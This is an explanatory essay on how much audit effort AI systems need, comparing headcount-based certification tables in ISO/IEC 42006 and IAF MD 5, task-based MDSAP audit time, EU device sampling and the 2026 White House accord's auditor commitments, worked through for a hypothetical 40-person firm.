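# How much audit effort an AI system needs and what should set it

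## What an audit is and how its effort is measured

An audit is an independent, documented examination of whether an organisation or system meets stated criteria. Companies have long bought audits of their accounts, factories and data security, and have recently begun to buy audits of AI. Audit effort is the auditor time, computing power, test runs and money spent on an audit. Whoever orders, sells or mandates an audit has to decide how much effort it needs. There is no agreed way to decide this for AI, and existing rules base it on quite different facts about the company or the technology.

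### Two kinds of AI audit

People use the phrase "AI audit" for two jobs. The first is certifying a management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation controls its work. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, lists what an AI management system must contain. A certification body, usually a commercial firm, checks a client against that list and issues a certificate. An accreditation body checks and approves the certification body. A standard for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in July 2025. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). Its scope includes organisations that provide, develop or use AI (IEC, 2025), so a company need not train models to seek a certificate.

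The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist that India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) uses to assess applicants, lists the relevant clauses of both certifiers' standards side by side. A first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the client's documents, learn how the system is meant to work and judge whether the client is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they use interviews, observation and records to check whether the client follows its own policies and procedures. Surveillance audits follow at least once a calendar year, and a recertification audit comes in the third year.

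This kind of audit can find a policy that staff ignore, a risk assessment that leaves out a product, or a complaint that nobody investigated. A reader can learn much less from it about how any particular AI system behaves. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 adds that a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit. The auditors may not see the technology at all. Before the audit, the client reports anything it cannot show them, such as source code or raw data. The certification body then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it can't, the audit must wait until the two sides agree on access.

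The second job is to examine a particular model or system. The main tool for this is model evaluation, which means running tests on a model to find out what it can do or how it behaves. Such tests can show that a model will help with a cyberattack, or that a hiring tool scores equally qualified people differently. An auditor can't tell from them whether anyone at the company would act on the result, or whether the next version will get the same tests.

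Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, divides the expertise along the same line. Technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and evidence. Neither background automatically qualifies a person for the whole job. Some products combine the two. Desai points to one offered jointly by AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and the company AIUC. It pairs an established type of report on a company's controls (SOC 2) with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

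### The example firm

A hypothetical firm has six AI systems and 40 people working on AI. All six systems run on another company's frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). One of the six screens job applicants.

A certification auditor might discover that nobody at the firm assessed the screening tool's effect on applicants before launch, or that the firm has no procedure for when its supplier replaces the underlying model. A tester who feeds the tool matched pairs of CVs might discover that it marks women down for engineering jobs. The firm could have either fault without the other, so a firm with immaculate records may still run a biased tool.

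The frontier model belongs to the supplier, and neither audit of the firm is likely to examine its internals. When a service lies partly outside the certified scope, ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to make sure that the client has dealt with the connection to that service and included it in its risk assessment. The auditor therefore looks at how the firm manages its dependence on the model, though a fault in the model could still affect all six systems at once.

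### Days, findings and the chance of a miss

Certification has a well-developed unit of audit effort, the audit day, which is normally eight hours of work by one auditor. Two auditors who each spend three days on a client therefore use six audit days. Certifiers use this unit to count audit time, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 defines as the time needed to "plan and accomplish a complete and effective audit".

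The count of audit days excludes travel to and from the client's sites. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the total must leave enough time for the auditors to confer and write the report. The certification body must also schedule further time, where needed, to evaluate the client's response to each fault found. It may divide the days among the team as it likes, but it may not go below the calculated total and must record its reasons for that total.

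The two standards are hard to reconcile on technical experts. ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes their hours from the audit's duration, whereas the audit times in ISO/IEC 42006 relate to the work of the audit team and any technical experts on site. This difference matters for AI because the expert may be the person best able to judge a model's test results.

Days are a poorer measure of effort when the audit examines a model. In one day, a tester can start ten automated runs or ten thousand. Much of the cost may come from computing power, or from elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Money is the only unit the two kinds of audit share, and comparing their prices does little to show which was more thorough.

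A certification audit produces a list of nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement of the standard or rule that the audit applies. The auditor has to tie each one to a specific requirement and set out the evidence for it. Before granting a certificate, the certification body must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformities and has an acceptable plan for correcting any minor ones. If it cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2, which adds to the audit effort.

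By this definition, a harm that breaches no requirement is not a nonconformity, however serious it is. The length of the list of nonconformities depends on how hard the auditors looked as well as on how much was wrong, so a short list may mean that the firm had few problems or that the auditors missed some.

To separate those two readings one needs the detection probability, the chance that an audit finds a fault that is there. Suppose that before anyone looks there is an even chance that the firm's screening tool has a serious bias. Suppose also that the auditors never raise a false alarm, and that they report no bias. If *p* is the chance of a fault beforehand and *d* the detection probability, the chance that the fault is there after all is

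*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

A clean report from an audit with a 90% detection probability lowers the chance of bias from 50% to about 9%. A report with the same wording from an audit with a 20% detection probability lowers it only to about 44%, which is hardly worth paying for.

An audit's probability of detecting a fault also depends on the kind of fault. An audit will nearly always reveal that a required document is missing, but it may have little chance of catching a failure that occurs once in ten thousand uses. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to tell the client at the closing meeting that their evidence came from a sample and is therefore uncertain. The written report must include a disclaimer saying the same, but it doesn't have to quantify the uncertainty.

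### Why the amount is hard to set

The buyer of an audit knows what it cost but not which faults the auditors missed. Those faults may surface years later or never. An applicant whom the screening tool wrongly rejects will rarely find out why, so the firm may never hear of the problem. The firm cannot easily compare the results of a five-day audit with those of a ten-day audit, and if both end in the same certificate, the cheaper one looks like the better purchase.

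That gives auditors who compete on price a reason to cut days. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary on the White House accord, a working auditor warns that those who do the work properly risk being undercut by those who don't. Desai describes a less obvious version, in which an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope, tests only what falls inside it and issues a favourable report that customers read as an endorsement of the whole system. Both writers make their living from audits and would gain from rules that shut out cheaper rivals, so they may overstate how common the problem is. But the incentive can be inferred without their testimony, because buyers cannot see what they are getting.

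Auditors who charge by the day also earn more by adding days in which they find nothing, and the buyer can't see that either. A rule that demands more auditing would therefore not solve the problem, and the firm might do more good by spending some of the money on fixing faults it already knows about.

As a partial defence against underbidding, certification uses audit-day tables, forbids certifiers from going below the calculated total, and lets the accreditation body check the calculation. These rules stop a certifier from winning business by quoting a two-day price for a ten-day job, provided that ten days was the right figure.

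### The White House accord

Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and so the question of amount has become urgent. The promise goes back to September 29, when President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary document of two pages with four layers of control over frontier models:

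- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports the White House's wording. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on its compliance. SpaceX is now on the list of companies in place of xAI.

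No published account of the accord gives a figure for how much auditing is enough, whether in days, tests, people or money. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the provisions on outside evaluation "broad assessment requirements" and notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different rigour. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that no date is set for the auditors to finish. On these accounts, a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31 for one week's work.

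It is unclear which kind of audit the companies have promised. Under the September text, the outsider assesses whether controls work, which is close to what a certification auditor does. The December statement has the outsider "monitor model safety", which sounds more like repeated tests of the models. An audit also needs criteria, but the companies may hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. Those standards concern the companies' controls, not the size of the audit. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may still set a figure for the audit's size.

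The example firm has signed nothing, but its supplier may well be one of the six signatories. If so, the thoroughness of the supplier's audit will affect all six of the firm's systems, and the firm will have no say in it.

### Four answers

ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists the factors a certification body must consider when it sets audit time, including the client's size and complexity, the work it outsources, the results of earlier audits and the risks of its products and activities. The list gives these factors no weights. Most disagreement about AI audits is over which factor should come first, and there are four main candidates.

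ISO/IEC 42006 and the certification bodies that work under it start from headcount, so more people in scope means more audit days. Laws such as New York City's rule on automated hiring tools, which requires a bias audit of each tool, use the system as the unit, so effort grows with the number of systems or tasks to check. Under the proposed AI Assurance Levels, four grades of audit depth for frontier AI, the most capable models would get the deepest examination, whatever the size of the company. The European Union's AI Act bases duties on risk and reserves the heaviest for uses that can seriously harm people. Desai also wants expectations to match the risks involved.

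The first answer starts from the example firm's 40 people, the second from its six systems, the third from the frontier model that another company built, and the fourth from the applicants whom the screening tool may turn away.

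## The case for headcount

Certifiers used headcount to set audit time long before they were asked to audit AI. When they audit quality, environmental or workplace safety management, they have to follow *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety* (2023), or MD 5. It comes from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which was the worldwide association of accreditation bodies until it closed on January 1, 2026. MD 5 has a table that converts a number of people into a number of audit days, followed by a list of reasons to adjust the days. It does not cover AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 does, and it uses the same method, which is easier to see in MD 5.

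### Why count people

A management-system audit examines processes that people carry out, so the auditor needs to interview those people and look at their records. For example, one person at the client may have written the risk assessment and another approved the launch. More people usually means more handovers between teams and more chances that a policy won't reach everyone it applies to. Sensiba, a firm that certifies AI management systems, starts from headcount for much the same reason. It says a larger number generally means more complex workflows and more documents to review.

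A headcount is also easy to check. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006, which contains the rules on audit time, recommends that a method of calculating audit time use only attributes that a certifier can determine on good grounds. The method should be simple enough for different certifiers to get comparable and reproducible results, yet fine enough to separate complex management systems from simple ones. The annex appears in full in the Japanese Standards Association's draft of an identical national standard, *ＡＩマネジメントシステムの審査及び認証を提供する機関に対する要求事項*.

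Headcount is simple and easy to verify. Payrolls and staff contracts exist before the audit, for reasons unrelated to it, and an accreditation body can check them afterwards. By contrast, two certifiers asked how risky a hiring tool is might honestly disagree, and each would have a commercial reason to give a low rating.

This is why a shared table is useful. MD 5 aims to make audit time consistent between certifiers, and between similar clients of the same certifier. Several of its smaller rules seem meant to stop certifiers from cutting audit time. A certifier may not reduce the number of days by planning longer days. Typically at least 80% of the calculated time should fall between the opening and closing meetings, so a certifier can't fill the total with planning and report writing. An accreditation body may also require a certifier to show that its average audit time is not significantly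 above or below the table's. Because the table is based on headcount, the accreditation body can make that comparison without knowing anything about the clients' technology.

### From people to days in MD 5

The certifier starts with the effective number of personnel, the adjusted count it looks up in the table. This count includes everyone on every shift who works within the scope of the certificate, including contractors. The certifier converts part-timers to full-time equivalents, so 30 people who work four hours a day count as 15. For a seasonal business such as a holiday hotel, it uses the number typically present in peak season.

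If a high percentage of staff do repetitive work (MD 5's examples include cleaners, security guards and call-centre workers), the certifier may count fewer of them in a quality or environmental audit. It has to document its method for the reduction and apply it consistently from one client to the next. Both the client and the accreditation body can see the justification.

The certifier uses the effective number to look up the days for a first audit, which cover stages 1 and 2 together. Some rows of the ISO 9001 table for quality audits appear below. The last column shows the days divided by the largest number of people in the band.

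| Effective number of personnel | Audit days | Minutes of audit per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1.5 | 144 |
| 26–45 | 4 | 43 |
| 86–125 | 7 | 27 |
| 426–625 | 11 | 8 |
| 2,026–2,675 | 16 | 3 |
| 8,501–10,700 | 22 | 1 |

MD 5 treats the bands as points on a continuous line, not as steps, and rounds the result to the nearest half day.

The certifier then adjusts the figure. It may add time for factors such as work spread over several buildings, staff who need an interpreter, heavy regulation, highly complex processes and, in quality audits, outsourced functions. It may subtract time for factors such as a mature management system, a site that is very small for the number of staff, the certifier's prior knowledge of the client and a high level of automation. The figure also depends on how risky the client's business is, and the tables for environmental and safety audits have separate columns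 for this (see "The case for risk"). MD 5 gives no numbers for most of these factors. The certifier chooses a weight for each, records its reasons, and gives the calculation to the client as part of the contract.

A certifier may not normally cut the time in the table by more than 30%, however many reasons it finds, but increases have no such limit. The example firm, with 40 people, would start at four days for an ISO 9001 audit and could not normally go below 2.8.

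The length of each later audit is a fraction of the time needed for a first audit. Surveillance should take about a third of the initial audit time each year. Recertification normally takes about two-thirds of the time a first audit would need at that point, so a client that has doubled in size gets a longer recertification audit. For a firm of 40 that never changes, surveillance would take roughly 1.3 days in each of two years, and recertification would take 2.7 days. All four audits, including the first, would add up to a little over nine days.

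### How slowly the days grow

From the bottom band to the top, staff numbers grow about two-thousandfold, but audit days grow not quite fifteenfold. Audit time per person therefore falls from well over two hours in a five-person workshop to about a minute in a company of 10,700.

Audit days grow almost logarithmically with headcount, so each extra day corresponds to a proportional increase in the client's workforce rather than a fixed number of people. From the 26–45 band upwards, that increase is between 25% and 57%. Doubling the workforce adds two or three days at almost any size.

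MD 5 does not explain where its figures come from, but it is easy to justify audit time rising more slowly as headcount grows. Some of the work is the same for every client, such as reading the policy and interviewing top management. And 2,000 operators who follow the same script do not need twenty times as much checking as 100, because the auditor checks only a sample.

But if, as this defence holds, extra people add so little work, the work must come from something that headcount only roughly follows, such as the number of distinct processes. The two may well rise together in a small firm, but in a large one they can be completely unrelated. The table has the same entry for a bank with 300 products as for a call-centre operator with one, if each has 5,000 staff.

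### The table for AI

*Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) marks Annex A as normative, so certifiers must follow it. Annex B, which contains worked examples, is only informative.

Annex A starts from a narrower headcount than MD 5. It counts people under the organisation's control who take part in the AI life cycle, again on all shifts and with part-timers in proportion to their hours. Contract staff count if they must follow the management system's requirements, but external service providers do not count.

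The certifier then needs to know the client's role. Producers design and build AI, providers supply AI products or services to others, and users put them to work. These are the base days for a first audit:

| People in the AI life cycle | AI producer | AI provider or AI user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 426–625 | 16.5 | 11 | 22 |
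| 8,501–10,700 | 28 | 18.5 | 37.5 |

Providers and users get about two-thirds as many audit days as a producer, and a client with several roles gets about a third more than a producer. Sensiba publishes the same figures in English for clients with up to 175 people, but it labels the second column "developer or provider", whereas the annex has no column for developers. A developer could also be classed as a producer, and for a client with 40 people that choice makes a difference of two and a half days.

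Audit time rises with headcount by an even smaller factor in the AI table than in the one for ISO 9001. An AI producer with ten people gets five days, compared with two for a quality audit, while at 10,700 people the figures are 28 and 22. The extra time that the standard adds for AI is therefore proportionally greater for small firms.

Annex A lists five factors that the certifier must then apply:

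- the number of regulatory frameworks in scope
- the number of AI systems
- the number of AI systems with a high-risk or sensitive purpose
- the number of third-party contracts
- the number of controls the client has documented

It gives no amounts for them. Annex B offers two ways to work them out.

One way to adjust audit effort is to add days for specific factors. Each regulatory framework after the first adds a day, and each AI system after the fifth adds one or two days. An additional system of a different type adds half a day to a day, and a high-risk system adds half a day to two days. Each third-party contract after the fifth adds a tenth of a day, as does each control beyond those listed in ISO/IEC 42001, up to two days for contracts and two for controls.

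The other way adjusts the base days by a percentage. The certifier scores the client's business on two scales and its AI systems on three, each running from 1 to 3, and looks up the two totals in a grid. If both totals are low, it cuts the base days by 10% to 30%. If both are in the middle, it changes nothing, and if both are high, it adds 20% to 100%. NSAI, Ireland's standards authority, which also certifies, describes a calculation of this type, with a base time set by the number of staff in the AI life cycle and percentage modifiers for regulated sectors, complexity, sensitive or high-risk uses and third-party arrangements.

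As in MD 5, surveillance takes about a third of the initial audit time each year, and recertification takes at least two-thirds. Annex A also requires the certifier to agree on extra surveillance with any client that has a high-risk or sensitive AI system. This can include indicators that the client monitors, and a change in them may prompt another audit.

### The example firm's days

The firm has 40 people, which puts it in the 26–45 band, but the certifier must determine the firm's role before it can look up the number of audit days. If the firm bought six finished tools from vendors, it is an AI user and starts at six days. If it built the tools itself on the supplier's model and now uses them, it has several roles and starts at 11.5 days.

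Suppose the firm falls under one regulatory framework, has the standard set of controls and no more than five third-party contracts, and that its six systems are of a similar type. The method that adds days gives one to two days for the sixth system and another half day to two days for the screening tool, because the tool affects applicants' rights. The total is 1.5 to 4 extra days.

Under the percentage method, the business scores 3 or 4 out of 6, which is in the middle range. The AI systems score 8 or 9 out of 9: 3 for the screening tool, 3 for dependence on one supplier, and 2 or 3 for having six systems in a firm of this size. For these scores, the grid gives an increase of 10% to 50%.

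| How the certifier classifies the firm | Base days | With added days | With percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI user | 6 | 7.5–10 | 6.6–9 |
| AI producer | 8.5 | 10–12.5 | 9.4–12.8 |
| Several roles | 11.5 | 13–15.5 | 12.7–17.3 |

A firm that builds and uses its own tools should expect the bottom row, about 13 to 17 days, followed by four to six days of surveillance a year. The low end may be slightly too high, because in Annex B's worked examples the certifier adds no days for a single sensitive use, reasoning that the base days already cover one.

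Every row of the table assumes the same 40 people, yet the longest audit is more than two and a half times the shortest. The firm's role and the adjustments account for all of that difference. A firm that only used AI would need at least 626 people in the AI life cycle to reach 11.5 base days on headcount alone. For a small AI firm, then, headcount matters much less than whether the certifier thinks it has one role or two.

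### How firm is the count?

A headcount is easy to verify if it means the number of people on the payroll, but the table starts from a different number, which the certifier works out.

European Accreditation's *Audit time determination* (2019), a published answer from Europe's association of accreditors to a question about MD 5, describes a client that reported 240 staff. The certifier's calculation template reduced this number to 98. The stated reason was that 140 factory workers did repetitive work. Leaving out all 140 would give 100, so the template seems to have given those workers no weight and also excluded two other people.

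The questioner asked whether any limit applied to such reductions, and whether the 30% limit covered them. The association answered that the clauses on counting personnel set no specific limit. The 30% limit applies later, when the certifier adjusts the number of days it has read from the table. Accreditors can, however, ask to see the formulas in a certifier's template.

The two discounts therefore compound. The table gives nine days for 240 people and seven for 98. A certifier that then found reasons for the full 30% reduction would arrive at 4.9 days, 46% below the starting figure, without breaking either rule. The effect of cutting the headcount is limited, though, because the days in the table rise slowly with staff numbers, so counting 59% fewer people removes only 22% of the days.

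European Accreditation did not rule on whether 98 was a fair number. MD 5 permits discounts for repetitive work, and 140 people doing the same few tasks may not need much more auditing than 20. There are no figures on how often certifiers discount this heavily, so this one case can show that certifiers have room to adjust the count, but not that they abuse it. The practice also extends beyond factories. European Accreditation's *ISO 27001 ISMS calculation of audit time* (2018) advised accreditors to use MD 5's effective number for information-security audits.

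Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 has no discount for repetitive work. The room for judgement lies instead in who takes part in the AI life cycle. One of Annex B's own examples is a company of 10,500 people, all of whom use an AI system that tracks their working hours and efficiency. The certifier decides that 427 of them are involved in the life cycle, which gives 11 base days. Had it counted everyone who uses the system, the table would have given 18.5. (In its 2018 advice on information security, European Accreditation took the broader view and included potentially everyone who uses the management system.)

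Sensiba's guidance differs again, telling clients to include both contractors and third-party vendors in their headcount, although a note in Annex A excludes external service providers. For most clients the difference will be small, but near the edge of a band it can add more audit time than it should, because Annex A lacks MD 5's instruction to read the table as a continuous line. A firm with several roles needs 11.5 days at 45 people and 13 at 46.

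Classification by role gives certifiers more room to quote less audit time. A certifier that wanted the example firm's business could classify it as an AI user and quote seven days where a rival quoted 15, even though both counted the same 40 people. The accreditor can check the classification against the audit programme, which must identify the client's roles. NABCB's checklist includes the standard's reminder that a client may have more than one role.

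### When software does the work

MD 5's reduction in audit time for a high level of automation made sense in a factory. A bottling line does the same thing thousands of times a day and logs it, so an auditor can cover a process that once took many people to run by checking the settings and maintenance records. The audit takes less time because there are fewer people to interview.

This reasoning applies poorly to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent that answers customers or approves refunds makes decisions that staff used to make, and its decisions may change when a request is worded differently or the supplier updates the model. An auditor may need more time to find out how the firm controls the agent than to interview the clerks it replaced.

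Under MD 5, handing work to agents can reduce audit time in two ways. If the example firm hands the work of 20 of its 40 people to agents, the table gives three days for an ISO 9001 audit instead of four. If the certifier also applies the maximum reduction for automation, the audit shrinks to 2.1 days, roughly half the original time, even though the firm does the same amount of business.

The IAF recognised that headcount can be a poor guide to a company's processes. Where a company employs large numbers of temporary unskilled workers in place of machines, MD 5 calls "the consideration of processes more important than employee number", and a certifier may, exceptionally, lower the count for a quality or environmental audit. MD 5 has no matching provision for raising the count when machines replace people. It does let certifiers add time for highly complex processes, and a careful certifier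 could use this to restore the audit time lost to the smaller headcount.

The IAF ruled out the automation reduction for workplace safety audits. It was also more cautious in these audits about discounts for repetitive jobs, because repetition dulls attention and so raises the risk of injury. Treating safety audits more strictly is sensible, and an AI agent that can harm customers seems to warrant similar caution.

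ISO/IEC 42006 handles the problem better. Its adjustment factors include the number of AI systems but not automation. If the firm replaced 20 people with agents, its base would fall from 11.5 days to 9.5, but each agent that the certifier counted as a separate AI system would add a day or two under the method that adds days. Two such agents could offset the whole reduction. If the certifier counted all the agents as one system, they would add at most a couple of days. The audit time therefore depends on how the certifier counts systems, a difficulty discussed in the next section, on systems and tasks.

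However, many companies that run AI agents will never seek an AI certificate. They will keep renewing their ISO 9001 certificates under MD 5, where the automation reduction still applies.

### Only a starting point

Accreditors reply to most of this that nobody is supposed to take the days straight from the table. Both MD 5 and Annex A forbid using the tables in isolation. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, goes further in *IAF MD5*, its bulletin explaining the 2015 edition of MD 5 to certifiers. It expects a certifier to work out which activities a complete and effective audit of each client requires, base the time on those, and then use MD 5 to check whether the answer falls within the guidelines. UKAS adds that the figures in the table are averages, not minimums.

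Annex B's examples support the reply. A medical-device company with five people in the AI life cycle starts at 6.5 days as a client with several roles. Additions for its three regulatory frameworks, eight outside service providers and two types of AI bring it to 10.3 days. The company with 10,500 employees and one purchased system ends up at 12 days. Headcount alone would not have put the two audits within two days of each other, but that seems about right given what there is to examine.

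The additions fit audit time more closely to the client, but they also make it less firm. A shared table keeps certifiers honest because two certifiers looking at the same client should get the same number. They no longer do once the adjustments account for much of the total. Within the guidance, one certifier could quote the example firm 12.7 days and another 17.3, even if they agreed on its headcount, its role and every score. For a client at the top of the grid, one could double the base days while the other added a fifth. To object to the lower quote, an accreditor would have to argue about the client's technology, which using headcount was meant to avoid.

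So the arguments for headcount don't all support the same use of it. Ease of checking and protection against underbidding are reasons to stay close to the table, but answering the objections about agents and small high-risk firms requires moving away from it. A modest version of the case allows for both. In that version, the table sets a minimum that no certifier may go below without a documented reason, and other facts about the client can only raise it. Annex A comes close to this because it recommends treating the calculated total as a minimum, although that total may already include a discount from the percentage grid. MD 5 gives certifiers more room to go down, since its table gives averages and it allows reductions of up to 30%. Neither document offers evidence on whether the days in its table are enough to find what is wrong.

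MD 5 may still change. In a general assembly resolution, IAF (2025) recommended that its successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, take over the unfinished revision, with the same task force if possible. It is unclear how far the revision has got, or whether the new edition will keep the reduction for automation.

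## The case for counting systems and tasks

Headcount is a stand-in for how much work an auditor has to check. If the auditor can list that work directly, there seems to be little reason to start from headcount.

One argument for counting systems is that faults occur in particular systems. If the example firm's screening tool marks women down for engineering jobs, an auditor could interview all 40 people about the other five systems without finding the fault. Small firms can also run many systems, because building on a rented frontier model takes few people. The ISO 9001 table gives a five-person firm 1.5 audit days. If that firm ran 30 AI tools, the auditor would have 24 minutes for each and no time left for the rest of the management system.

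A list of tasks also makes a low quote easier to question. A certifier that offers three days when a rival offers six would have to name the tasks it plans to skip.

### Ninety tasks

The fullest working rule of this kind comes from the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), in which one audit of a manufacturer's quality management satisfies regulators in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Japan and Australia. MDSAP's *Audit Time Determination Procedure* (2023) divides the audit into 90 tasks in seven groups and sets a number of minutes per task for each group. The certifier strikes out the tasks that don't apply to the client and adds up the rest:

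audit days = sum of (applicable tasks × minutes per task) ÷ 480

| Process | Tasks | Minutes per task | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 11 | 28.8 | 5.3 |
| Marketing authorisation and registration | 3 | 28.0 | 1.4 |
| Measurement, analysis and improvement | 16 | 30.4 | 8.1 |
| Reporting of adverse events | 2 | 30.4 | 1.0 |
| Design and development | 17 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| Production and service | 29 | 35.2 | 17.0 |
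| Purchasing | 12 | 12.0 | 2.4 |
| All | 90 | | 40.0 |

Forty hours is five auditor days. For a first certification, the certifier adds 25% to allow for stage 1 work away from the client's site, which brings the total to about 6.2 days. The total excludes preparation and report writing, and each certifier sets the time for those by its own rules.

The minutes are based "wherever possible" on data from the validation of a similar audit model. That is more support than MD 5 offers for its table, but the procedure doesn't give the data, and the time auditors spent on a task can't show how often they found what was wrong. Adding the 25% for a first audit turns every figure into a whole number (16.8 minutes becomes 21, for example), so somebody may have set the times for first audits and then cut them by a fifth for all the others.

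The list of tasks depends on the client. It has three fewer production tasks if the manufacturer's devices need no sterilisation, installation or servicing, and it includes only two of the 17 design tasks if the manufacturer does no design work. Each earlier nonconformity that the auditor must follow up counts as an extra task. The certifier calculates audit time for each site separately and adds time for critical suppliers where it thinks this necessary.

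The design tasks matter most for a firm with several products. In these tasks, listed in the MDSAP (2024) audit instructions, the auditor follows one completed project from planning and risk management to validation, software and later changes. If the auditor selects a second design, the same 17 tasks may apply again, adding about 4.8 hours. The time therefore depends on how many designs the auditor selects, so a maker of 50 devices does not automatically get 50 design reviews.

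Surveillance audits skip some tasks and alternate others. For a client to which all the tasks apply, the suggested schedule averages about 2.7 days a year, a little over half the time needed for the full list. Certifiers that work from headcount allow about a third of the first audit's time for surveillance.

The FDA's copy of the time procedure dates from October 2023. The programme has since moved its documents to another site, so a later edition may exist. The programme also revised the audit instructions in February 2026 (NSF, *MDSAP Audit Approach Update*, 2026). Chen still counts 90 core tasks after that revision in a trade guide, *MDSAP Audit Preparation* (2026).

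### A discount for small firms

The MDSAP calculation takes headcount into account at the end, by reducing audit time for smaller manufacturers. A manufacturer with up to five employees in design and manufacturing can get a 42% reduction, one with 26 to 45 can get 18%, and one with more than 100 gets none. To qualify for the full reduction, the firm must make only lower-risk devices, use simple designs or processes and have a good audit record. The certifier may give a smaller reduction to a firm that narrowly misses these conditions, but cannot give any for products such as implants, life-supporting devices or cancer tests.

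MDSAP added the discount to its method in 2017 for firms of up to 45 employees and widened it a year later. Health Canada's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Reduction of Audit Times* (2018) links the change to comments from industry, which was then preparing to switch to the programme by January 2019. The regulator called the cuts technically justified, but its notice doesn't explain why.

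IAF's *Application of ISO/IEC 17021-1 in the Field of Medical Device Quality Management* (MD 9) also gives certifiers a table based on headcount for the same kind of quality audit. The table below uses the June 2023 edition, which IAF reissued that November. The MDSAP columns assume a first audit of one site and one design, with all 90 tasks.

| People | MD 9, days | MDSAP, days | MDSAP with full discount |
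|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 40 | 6 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 6.2 | none |
| 10,000 | 25 | 6.2 | none |

The methods give nearly the same audit time for a firm of 40 people, even though MD 9's days include planning and report writing and MDSAP's do not. For a firm of 1,000, an MDSAP auditor would have to examine about 13 more designs to reach MD 9's figure, or fewer if the firm also had several sites or production processes. For a five-person maker of complicated implants, MDSAP gives twice as much time as MD 9's starting figure. That seems better for such a firm, since having a small staff doesn't make the implant any simpler to audit.

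### The example firm's six systems

A certifier could apply the MDSAP formula to the example firm, but the formula's minutes come from audits of medical device makers, so the result would only illustrate the method, not estimate how much time an AI audit needs. A task list for AI would drop tasks such as product cleanliness and add others, such as testing for bias.

If the firm built its own tools, auditing the first system and everything the six systems share takes the full five days. The auditor then repeats the design tasks for each of the other five, which adds three days altogether. The total is about eight days, or ten for a first certification. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42006 gave about 13 to 17 days for the same firm, but that figure includes report writing and covers different requirements, so the difference between the two totals means little.

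How the figures respond to change is more informative. If the firm grew from 40 people to 500 and kept the same six systems, the base time in ISO/IEC 42006 would rise from 11.5 days to 22, while the task count would stay at eight days. If it replaced 20 people with two new agents, the task count would rise by 1.2 days, but the figure for a quality audit in MD 5's table would fall from four days to three.

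The formula works badly if the firm bought all six tools ready-made. Only two design tasks are left, so the audit takes about 4.5 days whether the firm has bought six tools or sixty. Yet the firm still has to decide what each tool may be used for and who checks its output, and it can make separate mistakes with each tool. An AI version of the formula would need tasks that repeat for every system in use.

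The small-firm discount would be 18% for a firm of 40 people. But the firm probably would not get it, because a tool that decides who gets a job interview is hardly low risk.

### Sampling when there are too many products

Examining every device in depth would be too expensive for a manufacturer with hundreds of them, so European law uses sampling. Before certifying a maker of medium-risk devices, a notified body (a private firm that the authorities have approved to assess products) reviews the technical files for some of the maker's devices. Each file sets out the device's design, risks and evidence of safety.

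MDCG's *Guidance on sampling of MDR Class IIa / Class IIb* (2019), from the group that coordinates national device authorities, explains how many device files a notified body reviews. For Class IIb, the upper medium-risk class, the notified body groups devices by similar purpose or technology and reviews at least one file per group before it issues the certificate. Class IIa, the lower medium-risk class, works the same way but with broader categories. Over the certificate's life of up to five years, the notified body then samples 15% of the devices in each group or category, and at least one file a year. It reviews each chosen file as thoroughly as it would for the riskiest devices. Sampling doesn't apply to most Class IIb implants, so the notified body reviews every one of them.

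If a manufacturer has 100 devices in five groups of 20, the notified body reviews five files before certification and 15 afterwards. If a manufacturer has five devices, each in a different group, the notified body reviews all five files before certification. The TÜV Association's *Sampling*, a position paper from the trade body for German testing firms, concedes that this burden falls disproportionately on manufacturers with few products, which are mostly small businesses.

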